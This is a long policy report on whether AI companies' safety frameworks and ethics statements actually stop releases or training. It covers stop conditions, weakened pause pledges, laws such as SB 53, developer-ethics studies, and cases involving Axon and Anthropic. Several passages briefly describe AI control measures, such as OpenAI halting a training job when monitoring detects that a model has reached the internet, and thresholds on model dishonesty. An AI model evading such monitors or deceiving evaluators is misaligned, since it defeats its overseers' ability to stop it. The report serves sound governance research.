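METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Only Cohere had neither. The table summarises the clauses.

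| Company | Stopping release | Stopping further training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Withdraw the model if even interim safeguards are inadequate | Pause until required security is in place |
| OpenAI | Do not deploy a High model until risks are sufficiently low | Halt until safeguards for Critical models are specified |
| Google DeepMind | Gives examples of when the risk is acceptable | Gives the same examples |
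| Meta | Do not release a high-risk model | Stop if critical risk cannot be mitigated |
| Microsoft | Pause if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | The same |
| G42 | "Must be restricted" if safeguards fall short | "Must be paused" if security falls short |
| Amazon | Do not deploy until safeguards are adequate | None |
| xAI | Sets numerical limits on test results | None |
| Naver | "In theory", some systems should not be deployed | None |
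| Magic | None | Halt if tests for dangerous abilities are not ready in time |
| NVIDIA | None | "Mechanisms to pause development when necessary" |
| Cohere | None | None |

Some of these conditions are vague or only implied. Google DeepMind describes when it will consider a risk acceptable, but only implies that it would otherwise stop. NVIDIA does not explain when a pause would be necessary. If we count only explicit commitments to hold back, six of the 12 frameworks have one for release and six have one for training. Others might count slightly differently, since G42 promises to restrict deployment but not necessarily to prevent it.

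xAI has the most precise conditions, and they show that a precise condition can also be a lax one. To be fit for deployment, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which would allow a model that lied in 49% of cases. xAI adds that the expected benefits of deployment may outweigh the risks a test identifies, so even a model that failed might not be held back.

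METR lists unlawful discrimination among the risks covered for only two of the 12 companies, NVIDIA and Cohere. Their frameworks are therefore the most relevant to a biased face matcher, but NVIDIA's stop condition is the vaguest in the table and Cohere doesn't have one.

METR did not count stop conditions for internal use. This gap is important because a company can use a model for its own research long before selling it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use".

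At least two companies extend some of their release rules to internal use. OpenAI's framework covers powerful agents that only its own staff use. Google DeepMind applies its safeguards for automated AI research and misalignment to high-risk internal deployments, but applies its misuse safeguards only to external ones. Anthropic mostly promises disclosure. If it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already publicly analysed, it will publish an analysis within 30 days, by which time its staff could have been using the model for weeks.

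### The grades

The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and graded each company in six areas, including safety frameworks. Their grades for frameworks are below, next to those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
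| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The grades are a poor guide to whether a company has written conditions for stopping. Anthropic's grade rose in the same half-year that it withdrew its promise to pause, even though one reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The area has four indicators: how a company identifies risks, analyses them and treats them, and who is in charge. Each reviewer decides how to weight them. Anthropic did well for detailed definitions and for outside reviews of whether it follows its own procedures, and a company can have both without promising to stop. Z.ai and Alibaba avoided an F without publishing a framework, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

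The institute also campaigns, and one of its indicators, in a different area, is whether a company's leaders endorsed its call to prohibit superintelligence. This is a reason to trust the evidence it quotes more than the letter grades it gives.

The reviewers complained that companies rarely give numerical thresholds and often leave it unclear who has the authority to stop a release. Google DeepMind names only the "appropriate governance function" as the decision-maker. Meta's chief AI officer approves deployments, and its framework does not specify the board's power over them.

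### When a competitor goes ahead

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. These are four of the six companies that METR had credited with conditions for stopping both release and training. The other two, Microsoft and G42, were not in the index.

One reviewer said that all the developers excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors do not follow similar ones. This is roughly true of the four leading companies, though they do it in different ways.

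| Company | How competitors affect the rules |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It commits to delaying its most capable models only if it has a clear lead or if all close competitors have strong safety measures |
| OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards to reflect risks that other companies' models already pose |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | It may accept security that matches what similar models have |
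| Meta | One trigger for its critical level is that releasing the model would "uniquely" make an attack possible |

Two of the five companies with frameworks in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, have explicit exceptions. Google DeepMind and Meta have wording that could work as an exception. If a competitor had already released a model that made the same attack possible, Meta's model would no longer be unique, and Meta could argue that this trigger did not apply. The index describes no such provision at xAI.

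OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI can use it only if doing so does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's. The first condition could be strict, although OpenAI decides whether it is met.

These exceptions make the argument that AI is coming anyway part of company policy, because each company can continue development without breaking its own framework as long as the others continue too.

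### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment.

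Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) now has two lists of safeguards for each threshold. Anthropic plans to follow the first whatever other companies do. The second is considerably more demanding and contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, but the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For AI that could automate AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans include ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal development and published risk reports.

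Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0.

Tests turned out to be less conclusive than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

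Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards anyway in such cases. The uncertainty was a bigger problem for its other aim of using the thresholds as evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. Its second reason was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.

The third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, judged that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to pause until it had such security might have to pause indefinitely.

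All three rest on an argument about what one company's pause would achieve. Anthropic writes that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society, so if a careful company stops and the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

The argument is reasonable, but it leaves out how a close competitor affects the others. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, having a team close behind leads the frontrunner to take fewer safety precautions, so the race can become safer if that team withdraws. Whether a pause by Anthropic would help or hurt therefore depends partly on whether Anthropic is in front.

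Anthropic partly allows for this in an appendix on competitors, where it makes two commitments to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that are likely to be doubling the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

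Anthropic does not promise to delay in the remaining case, the one people worry about most, where a careless competitor is close behind or ahead. It says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic has added a "consider" similar to one that the Toronto Declaration dropped during drafting.

Even the two firm commitments may rarely apply, because they require "clear" or "strong" evidence about what competitors are doing in private, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell.

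### The case for and against the revision

Anthropic points out that it had left its higher safety levels largely undefined and could have defined them in ways that were easy to meet. That would have kept its promise on paper but made it meaningless. Instead, it said openly what it was no longer willing to promise. Google was less open when it deleted its list of things it would not do.

The new policy also adds some requirements. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors are dangerous too, the chief executive needs the agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission.

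These conditions govern how Anthropic decides, and a company can meet them and still go ahead every time. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore the pause commitment. Stuart Russell, one of the institute's seven reviewers, told it that companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

Anthropic's policy provides for the possibility Russell describes, though "planning" is too strong a word for it. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from other developers' models. A company needs such a rule only if it expects that it might keep a dangerous model in use.

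The revision probably also did some damage beyond Anthropic. The company had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and it credits the first version with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If Anthropic's example led competitors to make the promise, it may also lead them to back away from it. But the timing doesn't prove that this has happened, because OpenAI introduced its own exception for competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision.

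### OpenAI's changes

Besides changing its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic also has one framework for legal compliance and one for its own approach. Anyone looking for a stop condition at either company now has to read two frameworks that define catastrophe differently.

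*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. The proposal would reverse the burden of proof in the 2025 framework, under which training continues unless a test shows that the model has reached the Critical level. However, OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on the rules.

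OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Separating internal from external deployment is an advance on most frameworks. During research, models train without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026, in Japanese).

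The automatic stop may be the clearest stop condition any of these companies has published, because a machine can detect its trigger and nobody has to decide whether a risk is "sufficiently" low. But it stops only one job, presumably until engineers have fixed the leak, and doesn't set out when OpenAI would stop building more capable models. The 35 seconds is how quickly OpenAI can halt a model once somebody has decided to.

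### Proposals for agreed limits

Companies unwilling to stop alone might agree to a joint pause. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objected that each of these offers depended on several companies in several countries stopping at once, and that none specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

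In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI then promised proposals for "pacing the frontier". On 30 November 2026, according to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

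This has the structure of a safety framework, with a threshold, a test and a required safeguard, but it is shared between companies. If every company joined, there would be no reason for the competitor exceptions. Existing frameworks set thresholds for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, while a threshold on perplexity, which is a general measure, could restrain a model before anyone had identified what was dangerous about it.

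Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

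If Kaplan is right, companies could stay within the limit while their models became far more capable. He objects more to how the limit is measured than to the idea of limits, and his objection resembles the trouble Anthropic had with its own biology thresholds. A shared limit needs a measurement that competitors will trust when a lot of money depends on the result, and the companies do not yet have one.

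### What the law requires companies to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework. The framework must describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, how they use outside assessors, and how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must send summaries of the risks from internal use to a state emergency office, normally every three months.

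New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires frameworks with much the same contents as California's law does. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold of thousands of deaths. This difference helps to explain why the companies have written separate documents for California's law.

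Neither law requires a stop condition. A company has to describe how it decides whether to deploy, and it could comply by describing a process that never ends in a refusal. But California also requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives a written promise more force there than in a values statement. This requirement may also discourage companies from promising to pause, since they could then break the law by continuing. A company that writes "we will consider pausing" only has to consider it.

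The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This covers further training, release and internal use, the three decisions that METR and the Future of Life Institute looked for in company frameworks. The companies still define what is acceptable, but they must set measurable levels of risk and justify them.

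## Experiments and interviews: whether statements change what people build

A written promise can change a product only if the people working on the product act on it. In the most cited experiment on this question, software developers who read a code of ethics made much the same choices as those who did not. Interviews suggest this is partly because many developers already object to something their employer wants but lack the authority to stop it.

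### The ACM code experiment

The ACM describes its code as a basis for ethical decision-making. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, and gave them a short version to read and a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

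Seven scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. These dilemmas involved issues such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. The researchers adapted the other four scenarios from an older study of business students. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars cut emissions only when it detected an official test.

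For each scenario, McNamara and colleagues compared the two groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher than the other's. Running 11 tests makes a fluke more likely, so they applied a standard correction (Benjamini–Hochberg). They found no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals. Excluding the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page did not change the results.

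Of the 11 scenarios, the Volkswagen one is the closest to a decision about what to build. The table shows how many people said they would write the cheating software.

| | Read the ACM code | Told only of "strong ethical standards" |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

(The published counts label the answers only A and B. Building must be A, because none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story chose to build, and only 16 students in all avoided B.)

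These samples are small. For the professionals, a rough 95% confidence interval for the code's effect runs from 13 percentage points fewer people willing to build the software to 24 points more. Even if the code had dissuaded a third of the professionals who would otherwise have been willing, the researchers might not have detected the effect.

The comparison group had read that their new employer cared about ethics, which is itself a kind of very short values statement. The experiment therefore tests whether a detailed code adds anything to a vague reminder. Some people in that group probably knew the code already, since 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had one. In the scenario about taking company data home, 59 of the 63 students chose the more careful option, so the code could have improved few of their answers.

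The respondents were also only stating what they would choose in a fictional company. They could not lose a job or miss a deadline, and their only experience of working under the code was imagining it while they filled in the questionnaire.

Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, was careful to say in a university announcement (NC State, 2018) that they "were unable to find any effect". Others have been less careful. Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI*, report that the code has "no impact" on ethical decisions. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, write that there is limited evidence that ethics documents have changed how people design AI, citing Hagendorff, who relied on the ACM experiment. The experiment's 168 questionnaires are slim evidence for these broader claims.

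Earlier research had more mixed results. McNamara and colleagues list six studies of simulated decisions in other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present. They also list two that found no significant effect, one of which was the study of business students they were replicating.

They did find a difference between students who recognised the Volkswagen story and those who didn't. None of the 19 who recognised it would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggest that news stories might influence developers where codes do not. That is plausible, but the study did not control which students knew the story, and those who follow scandals may be more cautious anyway. The researchers also asked about the story after the scenarios, when a student who had just agreed to write the software might not have wanted to mention it.

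### What happened to developers who objected

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) started with developers who already had a concern. They asked people whether they had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on, what they did and how it ended. They received 115 survey responses in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military uses were the most common concern, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance.

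| What the person objected to | What the person did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in a crane-safety simulation | Reported it | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
| Rounded map coordinates that could deny people flood insurance | Proposed a "maybe" answer for borderline homes | The client refused, a manager threatened dismissal, and the developer quit |
| An app that tracked workers through their own phones | Proposed tracking them only on site | The manager said it was too much work; the developer resigned and heard that the client had cancelled the project |
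| A rushed update to hospital software | Told the manager to discipline or fire him | Management reconsidered the update |
| A system to identify faces | Argued that the team was too small to build it | The project switched to checking whether two photographs show the same person |
| A model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | Resigned | The developer thought the project had probably collapsed |
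| A contract the developer considered unethical | Turned it down | The company hired someone else |

So developers can sometimes stop a project, mostly when the employer or client can't easily replace them. The person who turned down the contract later regretted it and thought it might have been more ethical to accept and do the work badly. Another respondent did roughly that, deliberately writing a poor program for getting past spam filters.

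Widder and colleagues found that the more of the business a concern called into question, the harder it was to resolve. Companies usually want to fix bugs but are less keen to drop features, and an employee who objects to the whole business has almost nothing to ask for. One interviewee at a payday lender said that raising such a concern amounts to "asking to shut down the business".

The face identification case is encouraging because the change limited the system to checking a traveller against a passport photograph, a much narrower use than picking a stranger out of a crowd. But the researcher who achieved it was worried about bias and surveillance, and persuaded the manager by talking about staffing. A manager with a bigger budget might have approved the original plan.

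Refusing to take part in a project also doesn't necessarily stop it. Some respondents moved to other projects, including one who remarked that this hadn't ended the original project. Many could not risk even that, and mentioned families to support, savings, and work visas that would force them to leave the country soon after losing a job. One interviewee could act partly because a father's life insurance had made the salary less necessary.

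The sample limits what anyone can conclude about AI companies. People volunteered because they had a concern, so the study can't show how common such concerns are or how often objections succeed. Only one interviewee was working at a very large technology company, and many of the others were contractors or worked at firms outside the technology industry, which may have had no published AI principles to appeal to.

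### Staff whose job is ethics

Two other studies did cover large technology companies, where the people best placed to object might be those hired to think about ethics.

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than a thousand employees and a base in California. Most had formal responsibility for ethics. The researchers asked how these "ethics owners" did their jobs, and found that they worked within three beliefs common in the industry: that the most talented people should make the decisions, that technology can solve most problems, and that the market will reward the best solution. These beliefs favour checklists and better products over refusals. A senior research leader said that colleagues would skip an ethics process they saw as a roadblock with no value, "because they don't have to".

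For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies, about what stood in the way of their work. Coworkers were generally friendly to the idea of ethics, but the ethics staff usually could not require changes before a launch, and product managers controlled the time and money. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

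Product teams often came to the interviewed staff late, when the model was already trained and the launch date was close. Staff who joined at the idea stage had better experiences, since they could still change a product's direction. Several interviewees described a case in which the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature, which is much easier to accept before anyone has built it.

Ethics staff relied on persuasion to get anything done. One said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This is sensible and probably works when a face matcher makes too many errors, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the matcher works well and that the company should not sell it to the police. Greene and colleagues had found the same preference for building better products in the published statements. Among ethics staff,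 it appears to be partly a survival tactic.

A small minority of the interviewees described a stronger process. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project, and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". Most of these interviewees liked the process. It at least gives the committee formal power to say no, although Ali and colleagues do not report how often committees used that power.

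Elsewhere, individuals bore the risk of objecting. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a serious problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle without any protection. His fear was reasonable. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) finds that speaking out harmed whistleblowers' career prospects in 43–57% of cases across a range of industries. Those cases came from lists of notable whistleblowers, so quieter complaints may have ended better. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that American whistleblower laws generally protect government employees better than private-sector employees, and private companies build most of the largest models.

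Both interview studies may have missed some products that companies chose not to launch. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about these. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The same agreements might bind people who had quietly stopped a product and people who had failed to. But a product manager would probably know about a team with real power over launches. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

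### A larger survey

Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024, 60% of them at firms with more than a thousand employees. They asked what respondents would do under pressure to restrict freedoms in their work, such as by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. Of the respondents, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the matter. More than half said they had regretted the social effects of a project at their current company.

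The 74% may be less worrying than it looks because the example is ambiguous. Many ordinary security features could be used to spy on citizens, and a developer might reasonably build one while arguing for safeguards. The Volkswagen software, by contrast, had no innocent use, and 56% of the professionals in the ACM experiment chose not to write it. The survey also combines refusing with escalating, although a developer who escalates may still build the feature if a manager approves it. Miklian and Hoelscher treat the results as exploratory because the sample is not representative and respondents may have given answers they thought sounded good.

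They suggest that those who comply may fear for their jobs, feel a sense of duty, or believe that someone else would do the work anyway. The survey doesn't separate these motives. It did find that 81% of developers thought the beliefs of the chief executive or founder influenced their products a great deal or a fair amount.

*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) draws on seven interviews and a survey of 51 practitioners, and concludes that companies do not sufficiently put ethical guidelines into practice in day-to-day engineering.

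### When a statement helps

There are a few cases in which staff did get some use out of a written text.

One developer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed worried that a job-matching service did not vet employers properly. The developer urged senior managers to spend more on finding out what was happening or to "pump the brakes", and quoted the organisation's code of ethics to support the request. The developer later said a director had warned them that their career in the sector was "pretty much over" after they raised an ethical concern, though the study does not make clear whether this was the same dispute.

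Another respondent's company had a rule that nobody had to work on military software. This rule is more useful to an employee than a general commitment to human rights, because it settles in advance what the employee may refuse. The company can still take military contracts and give the work to somebody else.

An ethics owner interviewed by Metcalf and colleagues turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out problematic business customers. Her company used another organisation's public statement to help make a deployment decision about whom to sell to.

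Safety frameworks can help in a similar way. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a suspected violation, and employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results. An employee who wants to argue that a release breaks the rules therefore has the rules and some evidence to cite. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no guarantee of anonymity or protection from retaliation in the framework.

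These cases suggest that the ACM experiment may have tested for the wrong kind of effect. McNamara and colleagues tested whether a code changes a developer's mind, but the objectors in the interviews had mostly made up their minds already and needed to persuade somebody else. The interviews can't show whether a code helps with that, because nobody can rerun the argument about the job-matching service without the code of ethics.

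Researchers could test whether values statements influence decisions by giving managers an employee's objection to a proposed sale, with or without a quotation from the company's principles. They could also vary the quotation. "We will not sell face recognition to secret police" would probably help the employee more than a promise to minimise harm, which the manager could also cite to defend the sale.

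## Case reports and audits: what organisations did when a promise was tested

The most direct way to test a promise is to look at what the organisation did afterwards. Audits do this for many companies at once, but they depend on what the companies disclose. Case reports cover only one dispute each, but in enough detail to suggest why a company kept its promise or didn't.

### The White House commitments

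In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and the government set up no way to check them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

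The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has security practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits which staff can access the weights. The researchers counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. For each indicator, a company scored 1 if this evidence was sufficient and 0 if it wasn't.

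The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13% (four). The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned some points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

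A company that scored zero on a commitment may have kept it without publishing any evidence. This is especially likely for security, since a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and so have few weights to guard, and the first seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than any then available. The 53% is therefore better understood as the share of promised actions with public evidence than as a measure of honesty.

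The scores could also be too generous. The automated part of the search looked for actions since the start of 2023, months before anyone signed, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment. Without such reports, even a perfect score wouldn't show that signing had made any difference.

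A company earns no credit under any of the 30 indicators for holding a system back or declining to build one. The closest indicator is whether it reported on the tests it used to decide if deployment was appropriate. It could, however, earn a point for supporting research and development of frontier systems for problems such as climate change and cancer detection. This gap comes more from the commitments than from the audit, because the indicators repeat the commitments' wording.

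### The Seoul signatories

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to hold systems back if they could not keep the risks below their own thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework, which is much easier to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish one, including all three Chinese companies. That count matches METR's list if IBM's summary of existing practices and Samsung's framework for AI on devices don't count as safety frameworks.

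Twelve of 20 companies kept the easier promise, which was to publish a framework. A company still counts as having kept it if it later weakens the framework's stop condition, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Checking the harder promise requires a model that has crossed its maker's threshold, and OpenAI's Astra is one of the few public examples.

### Axon: an ethics board without a veto

Axon, the police supplier whose ethics board was in Greene and colleagues' sample, is the closest real counterpart to the maker of the face matcher. It had promised to consult a board of outside experts, but its chief executive, Rick Smith, had made clear that the board could not veto its plans.

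In 2019 the first report from Axon's AI ethics board advised that face recognition wasn't reliable enough for police body cameras, and Axon left it out. According to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said that "current face matching technology raises serious ethical concerns" and mentioned technological limitations.

The board's advice probably influenced this decision. *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, credits the board with leading Axon to abandon the technology temporarily. But Smith's second reason suggests that the product didn't yet work very well, so Axon didn't give up much by following the advice.

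A harder test followed in spring 2022. Axon's ethics board voted against a pilot programme to study drones armed with Tasers, according to Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers* (2022). A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Smith announced that Axon would develop them anyway. The company planned to place the drones in schools and other possible targets, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram an attacker if the Taser failed to stop him.

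Nine of the 12 members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June. In Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), they complained that Axon had "bypassed" its commitment to consult them. Axon already knew their views, because they had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before it announced the plan, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). They were presumably objecting that the company had skipped the proper process for a much larger plan than the pilot they had rejected.

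Smith said that the drones could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety. He had compared them to fire sprinklers. As the members resigned, Axon halted the plan.

The commitment to consult did not cause that decision, since Axon had made its announcement despite the board's vote. The public resignations and wider criticism of the plan seem to have had more effect than the vote, but members who resign cannot apply that pressure again. The Markup (2023) later reported that Axon had bought a company that makes military drones.

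Axon also returned to face recognition. On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of its face-recognition body cameras with up to 50 officers. They were the first force in the world to test the cameras, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The cameras capture anyone within roughly four feet of the officer, and a cloud service compares the images with those of 6,341 people already flagged in the police system. Officers don't see the results during the trial. Axon and the police say they delete images that don't match.

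A former chair of the ethics board told the Associated Press that he was concerned about the Edmonton police trial of facial recognition bodycams. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police had failed to get approval for it, Biometric Update reported. The trial was still under way in April 2026, when Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) quoted the researcher Kate Robertson as saying it was probably the riskiest police surveillance program of its kind she had seen in Canada.

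Axon did not clearly break its promise, because Smith had spoken only of "current" technology, and face recognition can change a lot in six years. But he didn't say how good the technology would have to become, and greater accuracy would not address the objection to surveillance.

### Anthropic: two uses it refused

Anthropic made its promise in the usage policy that customers agree to. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. Anthropic had already relaxed its usual rules for the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War in the court papers) to allow uses such as offensive cyber operations. But the policy had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

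Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy and couldn't see how the department was using Claude. The department hadn't treated the restrictions as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company's representatives that their concerns were "understandable" and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government or its contractors. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions,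 which would mean treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He had argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model could remove the first objection, as better face recognition removed part of Axon's, but it would strengthen the second.

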